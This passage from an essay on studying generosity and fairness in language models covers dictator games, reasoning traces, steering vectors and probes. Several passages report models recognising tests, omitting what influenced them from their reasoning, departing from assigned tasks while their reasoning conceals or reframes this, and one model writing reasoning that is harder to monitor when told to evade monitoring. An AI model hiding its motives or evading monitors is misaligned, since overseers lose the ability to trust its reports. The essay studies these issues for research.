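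Experimenters could also tell the model that the situation is real. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a special marker when it identifies a situation as a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model. The first statement would be false in most experiments, and economists avoid deceiving participants partly because people stop believing the instructions. George Gui and Olivier Toubia, whose work Cook and colleagues discuss, instead recommend telling the model exactly what the experiment varies. That makes its answers easier to compare across versions of the experiment, but also makes it clear to the model that it is in an experiment.

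Experimenters can also hide the recipient, so that the model's choice affects someone without the prompt presenting it as a decision about sharing. The donation bet partly does this, since the model's task is to estimate a number. But Qwen 3.6 wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted the good cause to get the donation, so it may have been trying to please the user. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues measured how much effort models put into completing a money transfer, and found that the models tried harder when they favoured the recipient. Effort is a promising measure because nobody asks the model to choose a generous amount. But if the recipient is too well hidden, a model may fail to help because it did not notice that anyone would benefit. The experimenter would need to check afterwards, in a separate conversation, that the model can tell from the same materials who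 gains.

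## What tracing the model's reasoning can add

An experimenter who knows only that a model gave $5 can't tell whether it considered the recipient. Some researchers who study people address the same problem with process tracing, which means recording the steps towards a decision, such as which payoffs a person looks at and how long she takes. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

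### Where people look and how long they take

In a mouse-tracking experiment, the computer hides each payoff behind a box, and the participant opens a box by moving the cursor over it. In an eye-tracking experiment, all the payoffs are visible, and the tracker records where she looks. If she never looks at what the recipient would get, she can't be choosing an option for its effect on the recipient. Looking doesn't show kindness, though, because an envious participant also needs to know the recipient's payoff.

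Susann Fiedler and her colleagues (2013) found that people with more prosocial preferences looked more at others' payoffs and took longer to decide. Ting Jiang, Jan Potters and Yukihiko Funaki (2016) used eye movements to infer what people cared about, such as raising the total payoff or helping whoever had least, when choosing how to divide payoffs among three people. These inferences broadly matched what the choices suggested.

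Response times can help researchers estimate how people weigh the two payoffs, as Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, showed with 51 men. Each made 180 choices between a default of $50 for both players and a proposal that gave one player more than $50 and the other less. In the researchers' model, a participant builds up evidence for or against the proposal in small steps:

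new evidence = old evidence + w_self·(self − 50) + w_other·(other − 50) + noise

He accepts if the evidence reaches an upper threshold and refuses if it reaches a lower one. This happens quickly when he strongly prefers one option, but takes longer when the options are close, and the noise is then more likely to determine his choice.

The average weights were 0.006 for the participant's own money and 0.001 for his partner's. Someone with those weights would want to give up a dollar only if his partner gained more than about $6. Suppose a proposal costs him $10 and gives his partner $40. Each step adds −0.06 + 0.04 = −0.02 on average, so he should refuse. But the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, so sometimes he reaches the upper threshold anyway and accepts.

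Participants chose generously 21% of the time. Hutcherson and colleagues estimated that 49% of those choices were mistakes of this kind, compared with 10% of selfish choices. To test this, they had the computer reverse 40% of all choices. Activity in a brain region that tracks value suggested that participants were more relieved to have a generous choice reversed than a selfish one.

The 49% figure depends on the model correctly describing what participants wanted, and the model fitted their choices less well when a proposal required them to give something up. A participant who disliked unequal payoffs might have had a good reason for a choice that the model counts as a mistake. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* uses a later model of the same kind, which adds a separate weight for fairness.

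Random variation matters for language models too. A player who wants to give nothing can only err by giving too much, so a small average gift over many answers may not reflect any generosity.

### Why a fast choice need not be intuitive

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more, and took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015), Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues pointed out that people also decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them.

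In their dictator game, 25 people took about 2.8 seconds over selfish choices and 3.1 seconds over generous ones. The participants also usually preferred the selfish option. The time difference disappeared when the researchers estimated each person's preferences and compared choices that were equally easy.

They then repeated the public goods game with 175 people and varied how much each contributed unit paid to every member of the group.

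| Paid to each member per unit | Average contribution | Faster half of participants | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Fast choices were more selfish when contributing was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. The difference in the middle row was not statistically significant. People may still lean towards generosity, but response times alone can't show that they do. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, also advises against drawing firm conclusions yet about how response times relate to social preferences.

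A language model's response time depends mostly on how much it writes and on the hardware. The length of its reasoning is also ambiguous, because a model that writes one line before splitting $10 evenly may be repeating a habit, or the choice may be easy for it.

### Linking stated values to choices

The content of a model's written reasoning should be more informative than its length. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) presents a method for studying that content, called State-Understanding-Value-Action. The state is the prompt, and the action is the model's final choice. Between them, the model writes sentences that either restate the situation (understanding) or mention a consideration such as fairness, altruism or self-interest (value).

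The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four Llama models and two Mistral models, all from 2023 and 2024. In the basic game, the model chose between two allocations, with payoffs of 0, 200, 400 or 600 points for each player. Each model played the game 1,200 times, and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o then labelled each sentence of the reasoning, and a research assistant checked a sample of 100 responses.

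Most models' choices depended more on the model's own payoff and the total payoff than on equality. In other versions, every model except Mistral 7B helped more after the other player had been helpful than after it had been harmful.

To see whether the reasoning was related to the choices, Leng and Yuan trained a program to predict each choice from the payoffs and the values mentioned in the reasoning. In the basic game, its accuracy ranged from 82.5% for Llama 2 70B to 97.8% for GPT-4. Across all the games, the lowest accuracy was 73.9%. We can't tell from these figures how much the reasoning improved the predictions, because the payoffs alone may predict many of the choices.

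A second analysis deals with this by comparing answers to the same prompt. When a GPT or Llama 3 model mentioned the total payoff, it was about 30 percentage points more likely to choose the option that was better for the other player. The GPT models were 15 to 25 points less likely to choose that option when they mentioned self-interest. However, a model can mention a value often without the mention predicting its choice. Llama 3 8B, for example, mentioned self-interest in every answer to the basic game, whichever option it chose.

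Leng and Yuan argue that these effects can be considered causal, since answers to the same prompt differ only because the software selects tokens at random. They are partly right. A person's stated reason and her choice might both come from a mood she never mentions, but two runs of a model on the same prompt differ before the answer only in the text written so far. Something in that text must therefore explain why one run was more likely to end in a generous choice. The explanation need not be the value that GPT-4o labelled, because the same sentence may also include a judgement about which option is better.

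The labels can also be misleading about what a choice achieves. In one of Leng and Yuan's examples, the first option gives the other player 200 and the model 400, and the second gives the other player 600 and the model 200. The model's stated reason for choosing the second is that it "leans more towards equity", which counts as a mention of fairness. But that option doubles the gap between the players, from 200 to 400. It also raises their total, so someone looking only at the payoffs would describe the choice differently from the model.

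Comparing runs also can't detect an influence that is the same in every run. If the word "divide" pushes every answer towards half, the differences between answers would not reveal this effect, and the model's output may never refer to it.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers can look for such hidden influences by planting one. They ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint.

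The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. For hints that exploit a tendency to agree with people, the overall rate was 53.9%. If this rate held in dictator games, a model that gave away half the money to please the experimenter would leave that motive out of its reasoning almost half the time. But answering exam questions is quite different from dividing money. The rates also depend on how one judges an acknowledgement, and Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

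Findings also depend on whether researchers examine a model's reasoning or its final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Studies that ask for a short reason alongside the offer, as Cook and colleagues did, may be collecting text that is closer to the final answer than to the reasoning.

Models can also give very different explanations for the same behaviour. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude both departed from their assigned task. In its reasoning, GPT-4o typically discussed the structure of the documents and never mentioned the departure, while Claude replaced the task with an assessment of safety. Someone who read only Claude's reasoning might have found it responsible, and would have needed the original instructions to see the problem.

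An omission doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false, though. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a short text must leave out much of what a model computes. Giving models more room to write made them mention hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it. Similarly, a person who explains that she gave to a charity because it feeds children isn't lying if she leaves out the advertisement that made her think of it.

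Newer models' reasoning may not be easier to read. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can control what it writes better and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent its architecture sets. They fear it could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning people cannot read at all.

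### Editing the reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers verify a model's reasoning before using it to explain a decision. One way is to change the reasoning and see whether the decision changes.

In a dictator game, the experimenter could let the model reason, stop it before it names an amount, and delete the passage about the recipient. She would then have the model continue from the edited text many times and compare the gifts with those from the original text. She would also need to try deleting other passages of similar length, to check whether any gap in the reasoning has the same effect. If the gifts stay the same, the passage may not have affected them, or the model may have reread the recipient's payoff in the prompt.

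A more informative version swaps the reasoning between two prompts. Suppose the recipient is poor in one prompt and rich in the other. The experimenter runs each prompt twice, once with the reasoning the model wrote for the poor recipient and once with the reasoning it wrote for the rich one. The table gives invented average gifts out of $100.

| Prompt | Reasoning written for a poor recipient | Reasoning written for a rich recipient |
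|---|---|---|
| Recipient is poor | $60 | $40 |
| Recipient is rich | $50 | $30 |

The model gives $30 more to the poor recipient when the prompt and reasoning match. Changing only the reasoning produces $20 of this difference, and changing only the prompt produces the other $10. Two-thirds of the effect therefore passes through the written reasoning, and the rest comes from computations that do not appear in it. The mismatched cases are somewhat unnatural, because a model may detect that its reasoning contradicts the prompt.

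Researchers have run tests of this kind on other tasks. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so a result from exam questions can't replace a test on dividing money. Zaman and Srivastava used multi-step questions to measure how much of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning.

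Leng and Yuan ran a cruder test on the dictator game itself by removing the instruction to reason. Reasoning made GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B more prosocial but made Llama 3 70B more self-interested. Their result shows that writing out reasoning can change a model's choice, but it doesn't show which part of the reasoning matters.

### Charging for the recipient's payoff

Another approach, closer to mouse tracking, is to hide the recipient's payoff and let the model pay to see it. The dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment could see it for free, but a request to see it is more informative if the model has to pay.

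With their payoffs, the dictator chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. The recipient gets $1 under one option and $5 under the other, with either order equally likely. If a dollar for the recipient is worth w to the dictator, her best choice without looking is the $6, which is worth 6 + 3w on average. If she looks and w is above 0.25, she takes the $5 when that gives the recipient more, and the average value rises to 5.5 + 5w. The information is therefore worth

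(5.5 + 5w) − (6 + 3w) = 2w − 0.5

She would pay up to 50 cents if w is 0.5 and up to $1.50 if w is 1, while a selfish dictator would pay nothing. The experimenter could estimate w by raising the price, without asking for a generous choice.

To get the information, the model must give up something it otherwise tries to keep, such as turns it could use on its own task. If it gave up imaginary dollars, it would again have nothing to lose. The experimenter should also offer a useless fact on the same terms, such as the recipient's participant number. If the model chooses that just as often, it is probably just curious or thorough. She should also check what the model does with the information, since an envious player would make the same trade.

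### When the reasoning is evidence of a motive

A model's statement "I want to be fair" needs explaining as much as its generous choice does, because the same training could produce both. The statement is better evidence if editing it changes how much the model gives in the way a concern for fairness predicts, including in games with unfamiliar payoffs. Even then, the model might write about fairness because it expects readers to like it, and then choose accordingly. The edit would show that the reasoning affects the choice, but not why the model reasons that way. Researchers who steer a model's activations also find that what it writes and what it chooses can diverge.

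An unflattering explanation is often more informative than a flattering one. Phi 4 was unlikely to win approval by writing that it was maximising its own share, so the remark is fairly good evidence that its offer wasn't purely generous, although it could have copied the phrase from writing about bargaining. The absence of such remarks is weaker evidence of generosity, and it becomes weaker as models get better at controlling what they write.

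## What experiments inside the model have shown

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its choice, but the influence must still pass through its activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, which two of the main studies use, each of the 32 layers represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which the next layer updates. Each list is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If a generous prompt produces one point and a selfish prompt produces another, the difference between them is a direction. A researcher can look for that direction in the model's activations for other prompts, or add it to the activations.

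Researchers have found several directions that change how much models give. It is harder to show that a model uses any of them when nobody has told it to be generous or selfish.

### From one word to 2,048 features

Zhang and colleagues used their "generous" and "selfish" prompts, which differ only in that word. Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 49.1% with the generous prompt and 22.1% with the selfish one. For each layer, they took the activations at the last token before the answer and subtracted those for the selfish prompt from those for the generous prompt.

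The resulting 4,096 numbers are hard to interpret, because a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions, so each number plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + constant

Here each d is a fixed direction, and each f is how active the corresponding feature is. For any token, most f values are zero. The autoencoder in this study has 64 features for each dimension, which makes 262,144 per layer and about 8.4 million in the whole model.

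Zhang and colleagues then calculated how far the generous–selfish difference pointed along each feature's direction. To avoid relying on one wording, they repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts. These included pairs with a pot of $20, $70 or $128 and pairs that used "prosocial" and "egoistic" as the persona words. They kept a feature only if it was active in every pair and always pointed the same way. Of these, they selected the 2,048 features (0.024% of the total) with the largest average contribution. Most were in the middle layers, with a peak around layer 20.

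To find out what a feature represents, the researchers compared the ten tokens it makes most likely with a list of keywords. They counted a feature in layer 23 that promotes "split" and "50" as a fairness feature, along with one in layer 20 that promotes "intermediate" and "middle". But a feature like the one in layer 20 could make 50 a likely answer without representing anybody's interests. The labels describe the words a feature promotes, and the model may use the feature for something quite different.

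Zhang and colleagues also sorted the features using psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They gave the model 90 questions that mostly need quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and 90 that need several steps, such as arithmetic problems. They then took the 983 features that were active often enough and labelled the one-third that leaned most towards the quick questions System 1 and the one-third that leaned most towards the multi-step questions System 2.

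This procedure would produce two groups of that size from almost any set of features. The deliberate questions also include a lot of arithmetic and counting, so a feature that merely helps the model produce numbers would tend to be labelled System 2. Zhang and colleagues say the labels are operational and shouldn't be taken as evidence of human-like thinking.

### Swapping activations between prompts

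Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the features affect giving. They ran the model on the generous prompt but replaced only the chosen features' activations with those from the selfish prompt. The table shows the results, with three of the averages calculated from the changes they report.

| Features replaced | Average gift | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | – |
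| All 2,048 | 30.5% | −18.6 |
| System 1 and System 2 (655) | 30.3% | −18.8 |
| System 2 only (328) | 38.8% | −10.3 |
| System 1 only (327) | 48.1% | −1.0 |
| Random unclassified features (327) | 48.6% | −0.5 |

Replacing all 2,048 features produced 69% of the effect of changing the word itself. The random features came from the same set, so the small change in the last row also shows that some features matter much more than others. These results are good evidence that the word "selfish" reduces giving largely through features the researchers had identified.

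They conclude that the System 2 features influence the final answer more directly. Replacing the System 2 features alone lowered the gift by 10.3 points, and replacing the System 1 features alone lowered it by only 1.0. However, replacing both lowered it by 18.8, so replacing the System 1 features took off another 8.5 points once the System 2 features had been replaced. The groups can apparently stand in for each other to some extent, so the effect of replacing one alone understates how much it matters.

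Zhang and colleagues also compared features that promote words about strategy, such as "half" and "zero", with features that promote emotional words, such as "sorry" and "glad". Replacing the strategy features changed the gifts substantially, while replacing the emotional ones had almost no effect. But the prompt asks only for a whole number, so a feature that represented the recipient's situation would be unlikely to promote emotional words at that point. The result therefore doesn't show that the model ignores how the recipient fares.

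### What the generous direction does in other games

Zhang and colleagues next combined the differences in the 655 classified features into a steering vector. They added it to the activations while the model answered a neutral prompt that contained neither persona word. Adding the vector made the model's answers cluster around an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero.

The same vector also changed behaviour in games it was not built from. In the trust game, adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. The reported shifts were also in the expected directions in the ultimatum game, in a public goods game and in dictator games where the experimenter multiplies the gift by 4 or by 0.25.

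Llama 3.1 8B therefore seems to use something in common across these games, but it need not be concern for the other player. In the ordinary dictator game, strong steering made the model's gifts cluster at half. If the vector made the model value the recipient's payoff more and more, we would expect gifts to rise past half. The clustering looks more like a norm of equal shares. In the trust game, however, the steered model sent an average of $43.20, which leaves it with $56.80 and gives the other player $129.60 before any return. Sending $25 to $36 would equalise the payoffs if the trustee returned a fifth or less. A vector that makes "half" a more attractive answer would explain both results, as would one that makes the model care about the product of the two payoffs, which is largest when a player gives away half in either game.

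The strength of the steering could help to separate these explanations. Suppose a dollar for the recipient is worth w to the model and the experimenter multiplies gifts by m. In the simplest case, giving is worthwhile when w·m is more than 1, so w must exceed

- 0.25 when m = 4
- 1 when m = 1
- 4 when m = 0.25

If strengthening the vector gradually raises w, giving should rise first in the game where gifts are multiplied by 4 and last in the game where they shrink to a quarter. If the vector instead promotes "half", answers should move towards 50 at roughly the same vector strength in all three games. Zhang and colleagues steered the model in both multiplier games, but tested only one strength in each direction.

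### Whether the direction concerns other people

The researchers also applied the vector to two tasks that have no recipient. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe asset and a gamble that was equally likely to double the money or lose it. In the other, it divided $100 between money today and an investment that pays 10% after a year. The researchers describe the results as consistent with evidence that people's preferences about risk, time and sharing are correlated. This implies that the vector changed these choices too, although they publish the distributions without averages.

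If so, the direction is broader than concern for others. Correlated preferences could explain this, but the format of the prompts suggests a simpler explanation. In every dictator prompt used to find the features, the model answers with the amount it gives away and keeps the rest. In the trust, risk and time prompts, it likewise answers with the amount it sends, gambles or invests, and it keeps the rest or receives it now. The vector might therefore make the model part with more money whether or not anyone benefits, or just make it write a larger number.

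Zhang and colleagues checked for the second possibility by steering the model on three reasoning questions whose answers are also whole numbers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering hardly changed the answers, so the vector doesn't raise every number the model writes.

This placebo test is weaker than it looks, because each question has a single correct answer, and slight steering may not change an answer that the model already gives with high probability. A dictator's gift has no correct answer, so the same steering could easily change it. Asking how much the dictator keeps would be more informative, because a vector for generosity should lower that number and a vector for larger numbers should raise it. An experimenter could also steer the model while it picks any number from 0 to 100, with no money involved.

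### Whether the ordinary choice uses it

Even if a vector passed these checks, that would show only that changing the activations along it changes how much the model gives, not that the model relied on that direction when it gave 46.4% with no persona.

The average gift under the neutral prompt is 24.3 points higher than under the selfish prompt but only 2.7 points lower than under the generous prompt, so the word "selfish" accounts for about 90% of the gap between the selfish and generous prompts. The features may therefore encode the role of a selfish character, in which case patching them into the generous prompt would impose that role. The eight extra pairs don't rule this out, because each also contrasts two persona words.

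A direct test would remove the features while the model answers the neutral prompt. If the average gift fell well below 46.4%, the model's ordinary choice must have depended on those features. Zhang and colleagues' patching experiment moves activations between the two persona prompts, and their neutral-prompt experiment adds or subtracts a vector, so neither is quite this test.

Cook and colleagues give an example of how misleading an effective direction can be. They built control vectors for Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Their method also subtracts activations under one prompt from those under another, but without a sparse autoencoder. One prompt told the model that it was "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other that it was "a fair and equitable agent". Both prompts then described the dictator game disguised as a currency trade.

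They added each vector at various strengths and collected about 100 answers at each. Offers changed only slightly in the currency trade. In the ordinary dictator game, pushing towards rationality moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. A vector from a task about trading discounts thus changed offers in a task about dividing a pot, so its effect is unlikely to depend on a word like "divide".

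Even Gemma 3, which had offered nothing in the ordinary game, moved towards equal splits when Cook and colleagues used extreme strengths. Finding a direction that increases giving therefore doesn't seem to be enough to show an other-regarding preference. It seems more likely that Gemma 3 can represent fairness, as any model trained on human text probably can, but doesn't act on that representation in this game. A model that offers half might also have a fairness direction but offer half for some other reason.

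The pair of prompts also contrasts rationality with fairness rather than selfishness with concern for others, and someone who wants the recipient to do well can pursue that aim rationally. The vector may partly determine whether the model writes in the style of an economics textbook or of advice about being fair.

### A direction from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang (2026; a different Zhang), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found their direction using moral dilemmas instead of an economic game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping coworkers, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered each one both with instructions to be altruistic and with instructions not to be. Another model removed the unconvincing answers, and Sun and Zhang averaged the activations over all the tokens of each remaining answer. Their vector is the average for the altruistic answers minus the average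 for the others, taken at layer 20 of 28.

They added multiples of this vector while Qwen played six games and explained its decisions. In the dictator game, Qwen gave $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. An average above half is hard to explain by a rule of equal shares, so this vector may be closer to altruism than the one in Llama. It also came from dilemmas that had nothing to do with splitting $100. But the altruistic answers used to derive it came from instructions to be altruistic, so the vector could represent a type of character.

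Subtracting the vector had a much smaller effect. Gifts fell slightly as the steering strength was lowered to −2, but stronger negative steering raised offers again in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may be separate directions, not opposite ends of one. As support, they report that Qwen's activations looked much the same with no instruction as with an instruction to be selfish.

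Damage to the model could also explain the rise. At large strengths in either direction, Qwen's stated reasoning no longer matched its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. A model that no longer follows the game properly might give more because its answers have become more random. Adding random vectors of the same length would help test this. If they also raised offers, the rise would not be evidence of altruism.

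### When words and choices part

Steering changed what Qwen wrote as well as what it gave. In the dictator game, as the steering strength rose from −3 to 3, uses of the word "utility" fell from 1.5 to 0.02 per answer, and uses of "kind" rose from zero to 1.1. The words and the choices didn't always change by the same amount. In a game where Qwen had earlier cost the other player $100 and could now compensate them, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of Qwen's altruism tripled between strengths of 0 and 5, but the money Qwen offered rose by only half.

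Sun and Zhang built a second vector for forgiveness in the same way, and with this one Qwen's language and choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it before, Qwen sounded more forgiving as they added more of the vector, but its choices became less forgiving. When steered, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a cautious amount, around $30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and to mention what it might gain by investing.

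This may result from how they made the vector. Averaging over every token of an answer captures its vocabulary and tone as well as the decision, and most tokens in an answer about forgiveness don't express the decision. Zhang and colleagues' vector, taken at the last token before a number, avoids this problem but may reflect the number more than the reasons for it. In either case, a researcher testing whether steering changed a preference has to measure choices whose payoffs she controls, rather than how kind the answers sound.

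Sun and Zhang also made two vectors for Qwen's predictions of how other players will behave. They rewrote the games so that the model had to predict, for example, how much another player would give it. The new vectors changed these predictions more than the vectors for its own altruism and forgiveness did, which suggests that Qwen represents its own behaviour at least partly separately from other players' behaviour.

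Steering could have raised Llama's investment in the trust game by increasing either its concern for the trustee or the return it expected. To test which, an experimenter could ask the steered model how much it expects back, or repeat the steering in Cox's version of the game, where the trustee can't return anything.

### Steering through a character's gender

Ma tried to separate influences on Llama 3.1 8B more systematically. Each player started with $20, and the model could transfer up to another $20 to the recipient or, in half of the games, take up to $20 away. Ma randomly and independently varied the gender and age of the model's character, whether taking was possible, and whether the players would meet afterwards. Subtracting the average activations for men from those for women should therefore leave only the effect of gender.

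Ma's ordinary results already raise a problem, because the model correctly stated how much each player would end up with in only 571 of 1,000 games. A model that can't identify how much the recipient will receive is unlikely to be choosing the gift for its effect on the recipient. In the 571 games it got right, the model gave nothing 35% of the time and half of the $20 otherwise.

To steer the model, Ma first worked out a decision vector, the difference in activations between games where the model gave $10 and games where it gave nothing. Ma then added only the part of the gender vector that lay along the decision vector:

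added vector = strength × [(gender · decision) / (decision · decision)] × decision

The added vector was meant to change only the influence of gender, but it lies along the decision vector whatever the variable. Vectors for age or for the chance of meeting would therefore point in the same direction or the exact opposite, and could otherwise differ only in length. The formula also adds the same vector whether the character is a man or a woman, so we would expect it to change how much both give, not the difference between them.

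Ma measured that difference in 1,891 experiments, each with a different combination of layer and steering strength. In 320 of them, the female character was significantly more or less likely to give. She was more likely to give in 315 of those, even when the steering was supposed to reduce the effect of being female. Steering strength was almost uncorrelated with the size of the effect.

These are roughly the results we would expect if steering had not affected the gender difference. Without steering, Ma's regression gave a female effect of 0.21, too small to be significant with 571 games. If the true effect were always about 0.18, the estimate would be positive in nearly all experiments of this size, and chance variation would make it significant in about 17% of them, or some 320 out of 1,891. Ma acknowledges that the manipulations show no clear pattern and suggests that the model's representations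 interact in complex ways.

Varying everything else at random is still useful. By varying how poor the recipient is instead of the character's gender, a researcher could find a direction that depends on the recipient's situation without telling the model to be any particular sort of person.

### Reading features in a larger model

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had forty copies of Llama 3.3 70B play the responder in an ultimatum game. The copies accepted or refused offers of between 10 and 100 tokens out of 100.

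They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations:

score = w · activations + b

Researchers trained a probe on the model's own decisions. For the ultimatum game, they labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and refused offers "low altruism". A high score from the probe means the property is probably present. The probe was right about 82% of decisions it had not seen in the preference games, which also included a choice between lotteries.

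Those labels don't identify altruism, because a selfish responder also accepts every positive offer, and refusing a low one can be a sign of inequality aversion. The probe could also do well just by detecting the size of the offer, because models usually accept large offers and refuse small ones. A researcher could rule this out by training and testing the probe on a single offer that the model accepts about half the time.

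Fan and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, for which Claude had written short descriptions. When the model played normally, the three most active features concerned payoffs in social contexts, cooperation versus competition in game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. The altruism feature they later used for steering was not among the ten most active, and it ranked first only when they turned it up.

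This is weak evidence against the model's ordinary decisions involving altruism. How active a feature is doesn't reliably show how much it affects the choice. Concern for the other player might also be part of a feature with a different description, and a responder doesn't need altruism to accept an offer.

Another active feature was labelled "Descriptions of experimental procedures and participant tasks in research studies". Its activity suggests that the model represents the prompt as an experiment even when its output doesn't mention one. Turning this feature down and repeating the game would test whether that representation affects the model's choices.

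### How far to trust sparse autoencoders

Feature descriptions are guesses based on the texts in which the features are active, and some are plainly about words. When Fan and colleagues asked the model for creative uses of a brick, its second most active feature was described as "The Russian word for brick".

The dictionary of features also depends on the random values from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, varying only those values. For a large autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features matched between runs. A feature that looks like altruism in one dictionary may therefore be split up or missing in another, so researchers should check whether their results hold with a second autoencoder.

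Simpler methods often do as well as sparse autoencoders or better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' messages better than sparse autoencoder features did, particularly in kinds of message that were not in the training data. The team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering models and found that prompting worked best and that sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler techniques. Fan and colleagues, however, found that autoencoders controlled the model better than basic persona prompts did, though their advantage was smaller over prompts with worked examples.

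These criticisms mostly affect Zhang and colleagues' claims about fairness, emotion and the two systems, because those claims depend on this particular dictionary. The patching results don't depend on how the features are labelled, since changing the activations changed the gifts. Zhang and colleagues could test how much the autoencoder contributes by steering with the raw difference in activations between the two prompts. Sun and Zhang changed giving with raw differences alone, as did Cook and colleagues, so the autoencoder may not be needed for the steering itself.

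Adding a fixed vector also has limits. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, cite evidence that models represent some concepts along curves, which would make the right direction depend on the context. They instead trained small changes to the parts of the model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, so the effects of these changes vary with context. This method did better than prompting on the AxBench tests in all six models they tried.

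Better control over giving doesn't necessarily bring us closer to finding a motive, since a prompt that says "be generous" also controls giving well. But the point about context matters, because other-regarding preferences depend on context by definition. Someone who cares about the recipient gives more when the recipient needs it more or when they give up less by giving. A vector that raised every gift by the same amount would make the model more generous without making it respond to recipients' needs.

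### What stronger evidence would look like

The most useful change would be to replace the persona word with a fact about the recipient. A researcher could write pairs of ordinary texts in which somebody ends up better or worse off, with no division of money and no instruction about how to behave. She could then train a probe to measure how well the person is doing, and include texts about damaged objects and about the model's own gains so that the probe doesn't just detect good news.

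*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer to this than the steering studies because it starts from outcomes rather than characters. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, estimated a utility for each outcome from the choices, and trained probes to predict those utilities from the activations. The predictions were more accurate in larger models. But a probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe detects, so a researcher would also have to intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses it.

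She would do this in a dictator game with a neutral prompt. If u is the direction her probe found, scaled to a length of 1, she can remove it from the activations at each layer:

new activations = activations − (activations · u) × u

If a model gives because the recipient would be better off, its gifts should fall when a researcher removes the direction in its activations that represents the recipient's payoff. They should fall much less when she removes a random direction, or one that represents the model's own payoff. The model's answers about how much each player would receive should also remain correct, because otherwise she may have damaged its arithmetic rather than its concern for the recipient.

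She could then tell the model that the experimenter will delete whatever it gives. The activations should no longer represent anyone as becoming better off, and the model should stop giving. She could also patch activations along u between a prompt with a poor recipient and one with a rich recipient, and measure how much of the difference in giving this reproduces.

The last test is whether the direction predicts choices that were not used to find it. A researcher could use its activity in a dictator game to predict which of several models will spend spare turns helping another agent, then compare that with a prediction from the gifts alone in that game. If the activations did not improve the prediction, they would be a more complicated way of measuring the same behaviour.

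A model that seeks approval could still pass many of these tests, so the researcher would also need to find a separate direction for expected approval and remove it. This may be possible, since Sun and Zhang found partly separate vectors for a model's own conduct and its expectations of others, but their evidence comes from a single small model.

Outside researchers can do such work only on models whose weights they can download. The largest model in the studies above was Llama 3.3 70B. For closed models, researchers depend on the developers. Anthropic has suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 to see how its behaviour changed, so a developer could probably do the same with a representation of the recipient's welfare.
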